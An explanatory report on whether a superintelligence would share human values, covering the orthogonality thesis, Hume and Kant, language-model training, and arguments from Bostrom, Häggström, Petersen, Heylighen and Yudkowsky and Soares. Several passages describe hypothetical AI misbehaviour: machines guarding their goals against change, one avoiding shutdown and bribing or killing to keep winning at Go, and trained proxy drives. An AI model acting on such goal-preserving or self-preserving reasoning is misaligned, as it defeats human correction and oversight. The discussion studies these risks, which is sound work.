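# Would a superintelligence share human tastes and values, and why do granted wishes turn out badly?

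## What it means for a mind to be clever and to want something

A superintelligence is a theoretical system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. People who write about it disagree on what it would want. Some expect it to care about what people care about, while others expect it to like things that people would find strange or pointless. A much older problem is that wishes can turn out badly even when they are granted. In folk tales, people who get exactly what they asked for often regret it, and the same can happen with any machine powerful enough to do what people ask. The genie problem is the gap between what people ask for, what they mean, and what would be good for them.

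A standard example for the question about values is the "cube maximizer". *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a machine with great general ability whose only objective is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. The machine understands itself and the world, including what happiness is, but happiness has no bearing on its plans because it cares only about cubes. The standard example for wishes is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. The two examples are related because a powerful machine that takes instructions is in the position of a genie granting wishes, and what it does with a badly worded instruction depends partly on what it wants.

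### Superintelligence and intelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover social skills and general wisdom as well as creativity in science. He left open whether it has any experiences and what it is made of, which could be a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and do far worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

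Since September 2026 the United States government has used "super intelligence" in a different sense. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order's definition, reprinted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers the same technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, so it would include a program that recommends films. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the order binds only the executive branch and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense.

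The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A program that can only win at chess would rank low by this definition. Some researchers want to add that an intelligent agent must cope with limited time and knowledge, but Legg and Hutter called this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They also pointed out, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, that an agent with no objective would show no sign of its intelligence, but their definition does not specify which goals an agent must have.

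*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" in much the same way, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom deliberately avoided "rationality", because some philosophers use that word for something richer that includes wanting sensible things. His narrow sense is a little at odds with his 1998 definition, which included "general wisdom", since many people wouldn't call someone wise who pursued worthless ends, however skilfully. The narrow sense is still more useful here, because if "intelligent" partly meant having good judgement about what to want, the definition would already settle whether intelligent minds want good things.

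### Goals, tastes and values

In this debate, a machine "wants" something if its actions reliably push the world toward it, whether or not the machine feels anything.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. The same activity can be either. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a man who learns carpentry because he needs a table and a neighbour who learns it because she enjoys it. They look the same at work until each is given a table, when he stops and she carries on. Bostrom mentions the tax return, which people fill in to avoid trouble that would get in the way of everything else they want. Most people value survival for its own sake, but a machine that did not might still try to stay in operation because it could not otherwise finish its work.

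A taste is a liking that its holder doesn't think other minds ought to share, such as a liking for a flavour or a kind of joke. *Orthogonality* has a dialogue between two birds, one of whom loves vanilla bird seed. He cannot choose to prefer chocolate, so his liking is not arbitrary in the sense of being up to him. He also could not argue an alien into sharing it. Values, including moral ones, are what an agent steers towards and would defend on reflection. Someone who values honesty usually thinks that liars are doing wrong, whereas someone who prefers vanilla does not think that chocolate eaters are making a mistake.

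The line between tastes and values is disputed. Kant separated the pleasant, which depends on each person's senses, from the good, which rests on principles valid for every rational being. If Anyone Builds It claims that even the deep conviction that happiness is valuable is a fact about how humans see the world. On either account, a superintelligence could share human values without sharing human tastes, or the reverse. It might protect human lives without finding any joke funny, or like symmetrical patterns as humans do without caring about human lives.

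### Hume and Kant on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason can discover what is true and what causes what, but can never by itself move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic did not give him that aim. Hume therefore calls reason the "slave of the passions", where "passions" means desires and emotions. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion such as anger or thirst represents nothing, so it cannot be false or conflict with reason. He allows that people may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not work. Otherwise, he says, no desire is contrary to reason, even that of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed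 than have his finger scratched. Reason can still change what people want by correcting their beliefs, as when someone longs for a fruit, learns that it tastes bad and stops longing for it. Hume thinks people believe that reason alone can move them because some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) accepts that much practical reasoning concerns means. In this respect, a physician's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing one are equal, since each set serves its purpose perfectly. But Kant argued that reason also gives a command that holds whatever a person wants, the categorical imperative: act only on a principle that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. Someone who plans to borrow money on a false promise fails this test,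 because if everybody did so, nobody would believe promises and the plan could not work. The command applies to every rational being, and Kant wrote that the rule against lying "is not valid for men alone" (from the English translation on Project Gutenberg, titled *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*). An end that reason alone assigns must likewise hold for all rational beings, and he argued that rational beings are themselves such an end, which nobody may use merely as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, this mainly limits what one may do in pursuit of other things and is only secondarily something to bring about. The encyclopedia adds that his attempt to prove that the command binds us seems to fall short of answering people who doubt it.

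According to Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?*, a superintelligence could have any desires if Hume is right, while the desires of rational beings will eventually converge if Kant is right. This is a fair first sketch, but it oversimplifies both philosophers. A reader's comment under the article objects that Hume never said knowledge leaves desires unchanged, and the example of the fruit supports this objection. The same reader objects that Kant's imperative is a formal principle, not an ordinary desire. Kant also thought that human beings recognise the moral law and often break it, so agreement about the law would not guarantee good conduct. His argument also covers only beings that are rational in his demanding sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, present AI is nowhere near that, and a machine could presumably become superb at choosing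 means without coming any closer to being rational in Kant's sense.

### How a language model comes about

Hume and Kant wrote about minds in general. The AI systems most people now use are language models, which are made by a particular process.

A language model takes in text and produces one more token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program then adds that token to the text and runs again, until it produces a special token that marks the end, according to notes hosted by the University of Illinois. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human writing, and it predicts the next token at each point. The training program measures the error, works out how much each of the model's weights (billions of adjustable numbers) contributed to it, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Through this process the model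 develops a great deal of structure that nobody wrote in as rules. In slides from the University of Texas at Austin, for example, the model's internal code for "sushi", minus "Japan" plus "Germany", is close to its code for "bratwurst".

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does little else. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares two versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, on a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The pretrained version continues the message as a passage of text. Getting such a model to reply as an assistant takes further training. Part of this training is fine-tuning on examples, which *How LLMs Learn* calls instruction tuning. Developers collect conversations in which an assistant replies as they would like, and train the model to predict those replies.

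The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and each answer receives a score, called the reward. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts how raters would score the answer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

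Developers never write a goal into the model. They choose the texts, the examples and what earns a reward, and the training program finds weights that do well by those measures. Several companies have set out in plain English how they would like their models to behave, but such a document can affect a model only as text for it to read or as a standard for the examples and the scores. The finished model contains no line stating its purpose for a programmer to correct. For this reason, people sometimes say that language models are "grown, not made". In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott finds the phrase useful for conveying how opaque the models are but has reservations about applying it uncritically, since much about them is known, including the task that developers train them to do.

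Two older ways of predicting what a superintelligence would want, both listed by Bostrom, don't fit language models well. One was to ask which goal its programmers had engineered into it, but nobody engineers a language model's goal directly. The other applied to a detailed digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit the motives of the person copied, whereas what a language model inherits from humans is their writing.

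### The views and the gaps

Four views compete on what a superintelligence would want:

- Convergence is the view that sufficiently intelligent minds would come to share certain values, because intelligence leads to the right ones.
- The strange-values view joins the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, to the claim in If Anyone Builds It that training most easily instils complex, weird and unintended preferences.
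- On the human-values view, a mind built from human writing takes on human concerns along with human language.
- The remaining view is that nobody can yet tell, so that a confident forecast of alien values is as premature as a confident forecast of human ones.

A wish granted by a genie can go wrong in three separate ways. The wisher may leave out something he took for granted, and get what he said instead of what he meant. A machine granting the wish may understand what he meant but have no inclination to bring it about. Or he may get exactly what he had in mind and be worse off for it, as Kant suggested of the man who wishes for a long life, which may turn out to be a long misery.

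## Whether intelligence settles what a mind wants

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on a graph, and on Bostrom's view almost every point on the graph is a possible agent. One superintelligence might want to cure diseases, and another, just as capable, might want to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis contradicts the common view that a machine clever enough to outthink everybody would also see that some goals are not worth having.

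Bostrom thinks this sounds odd because people have only met minds from one small corner of the graph. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different, had brains with the same parts and the same kinds of cell. An intelligent alien would differ more from us, though evolution would probably have given it some familiar motives, such as avoiding injury or protecting its young. An artificial mind need not have any of these motives.

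He allows some minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong goes further in *General purpose intelligence*, a draft of a paper he published in 2013, and calls the thesis false if read literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and others are so complicated that an agent might need five years each time it checked them. Armstrong defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal of manageable complexity that does not concern their own intelligence. These exceptions weaken the thesis only slightly, because they do not include the goals that people worry about, such as making paperclips.

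### Possible, no harder and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of quite different strength. The weakest is that intelligent minds with strange goals are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, states this as the claim that at least one such agent exists among all the agents that anyone could design. If describing a mind takes a million bits (ones and zeros), there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible descriptions, and the claim is true if even one of them describes an intelligent paperclip maker. The entry acknowledges that this reasoning is very general, since it would work equally well for almost any other feature of a mind.

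The strong form adds that a mind with a strange goal need not be any more complicated or less efficient than other minds, and that any difficulty comes from the goal itself. For example, no mind could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even. But if aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. According to Arbital, a mind that simply wanted paperclips would have no special trouble either. The strong form could be false. A machine might only be able to keep wanting paperclips if it had a blind spot that hid how pointless they are, and that blind spot might make it worse at thinking in general.

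A third claim is that the minds people actually build are likely to have strange goals. This does not follow from the other two. A pack of cards can have all four aces on top, and putting it in that order takes no more work than any other. But we can't infer from these facts how often the aces will be on top, because that depends on who arranged the pack and how. Bostrom notes that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in If Anyone Builds It that the thesis does not address which goals are easy to instil, and they argue on separate grounds that training favours strange ones.

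*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Bostrom's arguments are a reasonable way to show that nothing guarantees moral behaviour from AI. It objects that people then move from this modest claim to an exaggerated view of how likely hostile AI is. The objection is fair whenever somebody offers the orthogonality thesis alone as a reason to expect disaster. Bostrom's own paper comes close to this when he says that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. That claim goes beyond the thesis. It may be true of a program whose goal somebody writes in by hand, but nobody gives a language model its goals that way.

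If the thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee that an AI will be nice. Arbital concludes from it that people could build a nice AI, but that if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice anyway.

### Making cubes for pay and for their own sake

The main argument for the thesis compares a worker who does something for money with a machine that does the same thing for no further reason. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, the product is titanium cubes again, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

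1. A capable person could work out how to make enormous numbers of cubes if somebody offered enough money for them.
2. To do this, he has to answer factual questions, such as how many cubes a plan would produce and which plan would produce the most. He does not have to think that cubes are worth having.
3. A machine could be as good as he is at answering these questions, or much better.
4. Someone could build the machine so that its answers lead straight to action. It carries out whichever plan it expects to produce the most cubes, with no need for payment.
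5. This machine is at least as capable as the worker, and it makes cubes for their own sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that getting bored, or deciding that cubes are pointless, would not make the machine give them up. They compare it to someone who desperately needs to sell cubes to feed a family. That person might find cubes boring, but would switch only to something that paid as well. The machine has even less reason to switch, because nothing connects its actions to any judgement about what is fun or meaningful.

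A mind interested only in paperclips would still have a reason to study electromagnetism if doing so helped it make paperclips, so it wouldn't lose out to more curious minds by neglecting the subject. As Arbital points out, anyone who thinks the machine is missing a useful strategy is claiming to know more about making paperclips than a superintelligence does.

This is a good argument that such minds are possible, but it is less secure as an argument for the strong form because its fourth step is doubtful. The paid worker has many other wants, and these may be part of what makes him good at learning, noticing problems and dealing with people. The argument assumes that someone could remove all of them and leave his abilities intact. Its defenders would say that the machine can do whatever the worker does as a means to making cubes. But whether a mind could develop those abilities while caring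 only about cubes depends on how minds are built, and we can't settle that by imagining the finished machine.

The dialogue about vanilla bird seed is part of a longer story by Yudkowsky and Soares, which is meant to weaken the feeling that aliens would surely come to share our values. The intelligent birds in the story evolved to find it "correct" to have a prime number of stones in a nest, so thirteen is correct and nine is not. The male bird expects other intelligent species to see this eventually. The female bird disagrees. She thinks thirteen really is the right answer to the question the birds ask, so correctness isn't arbitrary, but that aliens would not be asking that question.

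She compares it to humour. Good jokes have some complicated property that the birds' brains detect and enjoy, and an alien could learn to detect it without enjoying it. The male bird points out that a rich, spacefaring species could easily put the right number of stones in its nests. She answers that how easy it would be is irrelevant. Aliens might well want to change themselves and take on new goals, but they would have no reason to choose the birds' goals. She thinks love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species, because they seem to depend less on accidents of history, but she is less hopeful about machines.

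The story works because the reader can see that the birds' conviction, however deep, comes from their history. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of human convictions about happiness, but the story does not prove it. A prime number of stones does not seem to do anybody any good, whereas pain seems bad to whoever feels it. A reader who thinks the badness of pain is a fact, like a fact of arithmetic, can agree with everything the female bird says about nests and still deny that it applies to pain.

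### What a denial would have to claim

Armstrong tries to put the burden of proof on those who reject the thesis. If there were some goal that no highly intelligent agent could have, then a whole society that wanted to build a highly intelligent agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and vast resources. No training or course of evolution could produce one. The society could not even pursue the goal effectively itself, since a society can also count as an agent. Armstrong thinks these are extraordinary claims to make about any goal, and that people should accept the thesis in theory until somebody names such a goal and explains why no highly intelligent agent could have it.

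He then argues that people could build such agents if they could build human-level AI at all. Humans already want a huge variety of things, as saints, serial killers and conceptual artists show, and he assumes that an AI could have any goal that some human has had. For goals beyond these, he gives the example of a person with a gun to his head, who will work hard at almost anything the gunman orders and is no less intelligent for it. A programmer could build both roles into one machine. One part would be clever and would want above all to survive, while the other would only check whether the clever part was achieving some goal, and punish it if not. The second part can be quite stupid, but it must be able to tell whether the goal is being met, so the method suits goals that are easy to check, such as a count of paperclips, much better than goals such as justice.

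Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligence. Under what he calls incompleteness, humans could not design a superintelligence to have some goals. Under convergence, every superintelligence they designed would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the thesis, but it would not reassure anyone, since the missing goals might be ones nobody cares about. People who expect a superintelligence to be good because it is intelligent need convergence to be true.

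One objection to convergence is that it implies every group with immoral aims must fail to stop its machine from developing a conscience, however hard it tries. Armstrong also asks why a failure to hit the intended goal should always end in the same place, when accidents and faulty work usually scatter results more widely. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is a little unfair, because a chess computer has no information about hunger, and those who believe in convergence are thinking of a machine that understands hunger very well.

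### Moral truths that would move any intelligent mind

Some of the remaining objections depend on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether any are true. Others depend on how minds are built, and people could in principle settle those by building and studying more minds.

The best-known argument for convergence is metaethical and starts from moral realism, the view that some things are right or worth pursuing whatever anyone happens to want. A superintelligence would need to know a great deal of mathematics, which can't be learned by observation alone. If it could discover mathematical truths, it would be strange if it couldn't discover moral ones too. Once it understood that a happy life is worth having and a heap of paperclips is not, it would act accordingly if it were fully rational. Humans seem to have done something similar. Evolution shaped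 their brains for survival and reproduction, yet people have used them to criticise instincts and customs they once took for granted.

On this view, it matters little that one can imagine a brilliant paperclip maker. One can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it stubbornly rejects, but nobody expects a generally intelligent machine to turn out like that. Put this way, the argument is about which minds are likely, so it does not challenge the weakest form of the orthogonality thesis.

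Both sides use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and if one final goal can be irrational, perhaps the goal of turning everyone into paperclips is irrational too.

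Bostrom replies that even if Parfit is right, the man need not be unintelligent. He could be an excellent planner who lacks some further sensitivity to good reasons. The example arguably helps Bostrom, because Parfit stipulated that the man has the preference without any false beliefs. Similarly, Bostrom argues that there may be moral truths that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, but a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Arbital points out that refusing to call such a machine intelligent would make no difference if it could build a shell around a star to collect its energy.

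A more common reply is that knowing what is good is different from being moved by it. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. The cube maximizer in *If Anyone Builds It* could get top marks in an ethics exam and still do whatever makes the most cubes. Similarly, a con artist may know exactly what his victims think is fair and still cheat them.

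A defender of convergence may say that the con artist does not *really* understand that fraud is wrong. But if nobody counts as really understanding until he is moved, the claim that understanding moves people is true by definition, and we can't use it to work out what to expect from a machine that can predict every human moral judgement.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what convergence on moral truth would require. An objectively true morality must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that has learned it must act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers disagree about all three parts. The last is especially demanding, since many philosophers who connect moral judgement with motivation make a weaker claim. According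 to Arbital, they usually mean that someone who calls something right is partly saying that it motivates the speaker, which does not imply that it would motivate a paperclip maker. Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but he does not rule it out.

Even if a superintelligence acted on the true morality, it might not want what humans want, and the result might not be good for people. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not an efficient way to produce pleasure, so a machine that followed this morality would have a strong reason to take people apart and turn their matter into something that felt more pleasure. Bostrom suggested that humans might give up almost the whole universe to be used this way and keep the Milky Way for themselves.

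### Whether a machine would revise its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to using the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI might destroy humanity. As they reconstruct it, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, but to a greater degree. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrow sense of skill at reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow.

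They do not think the argument can be repaired by sticking to one meaning. Programs with instrumental intelligence, such as AlphaGo, already play the board game Go far better than people, but they threaten no one because they have no information about the world outside the game. General intelligence does not help the argument either, they argue, because humans can think about their goals and sometimes change them. A person who had grown up wanting to count grains of sand could ask himself why he bothered. A machine with every human mental ability, at a higher level, ought to be able to do the same.

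Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. But they never suppose that it might also realise that killing everyone is bad. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the machine can have the other thoughts but not this one.

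Häggström, a mathematician, answers that the machine can consider all of these thoughts, including the moral ones, but that this doesn't settle whether it will accept them or what it will do about them. Intelligence makes some beliefs less likely, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent machine will see that. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the machine may agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway. The realisation would stop it only if there were a kind of badness that every intelligent mind had to care about, which is the Tall Order again.

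This seems to answer the charge of ambiguity. A machine could have general intelligence, including the ability to think about its goals, and still keep them. The dispute is mostly about metaethics, though it looked like one about the word "intelligence".

Häggström still has to explain why the machine would keep its goals when it did think about them. Müller and Cannon ask whether it would be unable to reflect on its goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Häggström denies that a superintelligence would be unable to reflect. He also thinks it makes no sense to say that it would not act on its goals, because a machine's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals and bases his case on the claim that it would rarely revise them.

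Suppose a paperclip maker asks itself whether it would be better to protect ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would almost certainly lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. Arbital makes the same point with Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it.

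Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. He thinks it would matter more to a software mind than survival, since a program that can copy itself may not care which copy lasts as long as its goal does. The reasoning applies only to final goals, because an agent will drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better way to achieve its final one.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and judge its goal by a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then have been, all along, to make paperclips only until something better by that standard turned up. He has since admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which someone who believes in the Tall Order will deny.

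In some cases, a machine would also change its goal willingly. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and demands that it adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the stronger AI will build and look after a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maker works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its own goal. Häggström notes that the machine would do this if it followed either of the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not if it followed functional decision theory, a newer theory partly meant to make agents immune to blackmail.

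Bostrom lists four other situations in which an agent may change its goals:

- Nobody will make deals with it unless they can trust it, so it makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets others check that it has done so.
- Others care about what it wants, and it changes its goals to please or annoy them.
- It already has a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal takes up memory and will almost never make a difference, so it deletes that part.

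In nearly all of these cases, a mind uses its old goal to choose the new one, so the cases give little support to the idea that reflection leads to moral truth. The case of promises offers the most hope for convergence, because machines with very different goals might all find it useful to become trustworthy. But this works only if others can check what a machine wants and the machine needs their cooperation. A superintelligence much more powerful than everyone else might not need it.

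Goal preservation also assumes that a mind knows its final goals. Bostrom and Häggström both suggest that humans let their goals drift partly because they do not know what their final goals are. A machine whose developers never wrote a goal into it might be in the same position.

### Goals that a machine would have to learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that any superintelligence with a complicated goal would be in something like this position, and that this makes ethical behaviour more likely than Bostrom thinks. Even making paperclips is a complicated goal, because it is unclear what counts as a paperclip. A staple might count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that would snap on first use. It is also unclear whether a clip counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips. If paperclips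 have to be usable, the machine is much less dangerous. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

However, the idea of learning a final goal faces a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Learning means correcting something by a standard. If the machine corrects its goal by a further standard, meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything.

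People seem able to learn what to value. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, and readers think he has learned something. One could say he always wanted to be happy and only found a better way to be so, but "happiness" is so vague that finding out what it involves is much the same as finding out what he wants. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, thinks people do this by looking for coherence, which means making their beliefs and goals fit together with as few conflicts as possible. Petersen compares this to planning the seating at a wedding. No guest's place is fixed from the start, and the planner estimates how well each pair of guests will get on, then tries different arrangements to find the one with the highest total.

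Petersen sees the same kind of reasoning in a design that Bostrom favours. The machine considers many utility functions, which are rules that give each possible world a score. It does not know which one is correct, so it assigns each a probability in the light of what it knows about the world, and then acts on the average:

Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) × P(Uᵢ is the correct one, given w)

Here w is a possible world, and Uᵢ(w) is the score that candidate rule i gives it. As the machine learns more, the probabilities change, and so does what it tries to do. Bostrom says that its final goal stays the same and only its beliefs about the goal change. His example is a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. Petersen notes that such a machine would have little incentive to harm people while it was finding out what those values were, since harming people would probably go against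 them.

Petersen argues from coherence to ethics by returning to the man who does not care about future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street described a woman named Hortense with the same quirk, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she plans badly even by Bostrom's standards, because her goals change from one day to the next. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen is confident that a superintelligence would also hold other beliefs that, combined with coherence, would be enough for it to behave ethically. One such belief might be Parfit's view that the difference between oneself and other people is less deep than it seems. If that is true,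 the reasons to cooperate with one's future selves may extend to everyone else.

The argument's weak point is that a paperclip maker is not much like Hortense. It always wants the same thing, so its wants don't conflict with those of its future selves. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. In his 2020 paper, Petersen writes that an agent cannot seek coherence for its own sake but has to begin with some wants, whether for food or for images of paperclips. The wants it ends up with will then depend on the ones it began with. He adds that his earlier argument was the best comfort he could come up with in response to Bostrom, and that it was "pretty cold".

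His point about learning still holds. If a machine has to work out what its goal is, it is too simple to say that it guards a fixed goal from the first day, and its developers may be able to influence the result. That part of the dispute is about how minds are built, while whether coherence would require a machine to care about others is a question for metaethics.

### Intelligence and values that develop together

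The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that intelligence could not work if it were separate from values. He starts from animals. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a valuation (the berry is bad) and a prediction (it may be poisonous). The animal also sees selectively, noticing dangers and opportunities and mostly ignoring the rest of its surroundings. Knowledge and values evolved together because both helped animals survive, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs.

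Heylighen thinks machines face the same requirement because nobody can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision, which is known as the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns. That makes about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. For a 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. A mind therefore needs some way to pick out the few possibilities that deserve attention, and he thinks values do this. A machine that judged everything by its effect on the number of paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and would never finish. Language models have absorbed their values from human writing along with their knowledge, so he concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply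 to them.

If Heylighen is right, the strong form of the thesis is false, because a mind with one simple goal would be much less capable than a mind with many values. But a factory manager who makes paperclips for money faces the frame problem just as much. Instead of listing every possible obstacle, he has learned from experience which ones affect production. He needs this sense of what is relevant, and it can serve whatever goal he has.

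Chess programs do something similar. In Petersen's example, AlphaZero played against itself for a few hours and learned that it usually does better when it keeps its queen. It now treats the queen as valuable, but will give her up if that wins the game. It has acquired useful local values that all serve a single narrow goal. Heylighen could reply that he is talking about the open world, most of which lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of chess. This does limit the example, which shows that a rich sense of relevance can serve one goal within a game, but not that a machine could learn to run a factory or win an argument in the same way. Whether one could is a question about how minds are built, not about whether moral truths exist, so only experience with such machines could settle it.

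Even if every intelligent mind needs values, those values don't have to be human. On Heylighen's account, animals value what helped their ancestors survive, and different animals have survived in different ways. He also makes an exception for AI agents that compete to copy themselves, which he thinks could evolve their own values and might, for example, compete with people for electricity. So although he rejects the separation of intelligence from values, he thinks a mind's values depend on what people or circumstances select it for, not on intelligence alone. He thinks people have so far selected language models for being useful.

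## The case that a trained mind will like strange things

In *You Don't Get What You Train For*, a chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that training favours strange goals. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that an AI would probably steer toward something people find pointless and alien whatever its developers asked for, and that human extinction would be a side effect. That developers might ask for evil or foolish things is not their main worry.

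Their argument is about gradient descent, the name for the gradual adjustment of a model's weights in training. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Training selects behaviour. Gradient descent strengthens whatever in the model leads to high-scoring answers, and the score depends only on what the model does.
2. Many different drives lead to the same behaviour in training. An AI that wanted to help people and an AI that wanted people to call it helpful could give the same answers and earn the same scores.
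3. The drives that take hold are usually proxies, meaning stand-ins that match the intended goal in familiar cases. Training tends to find whichever drive is easiest to build and improves the score soonest.
4. A more capable AI has options that never came up in training, including some that it invents.
5. Some of these options satisfy the proxy far better than anything the developers had in mind, and do nothing for the intended goal. The AI prefers them.

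Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", as quoted in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They use squirrels to explain why proxies come first. In principle, a squirrel could hide nuts because it understood winter and hunger and planned to survive them. But such planning takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved one. A bare urge to hide nuts was much easier to evolve. The urge works, though not very well, since a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore a visible leak if experimenters have silenced it. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks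 the same applies to AI. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that a model has to start working reasonably well while it is still too simple to plan, and that the shallow drives that help it then get mixed up with everything it learns later.

### Ice cream and sweeteners

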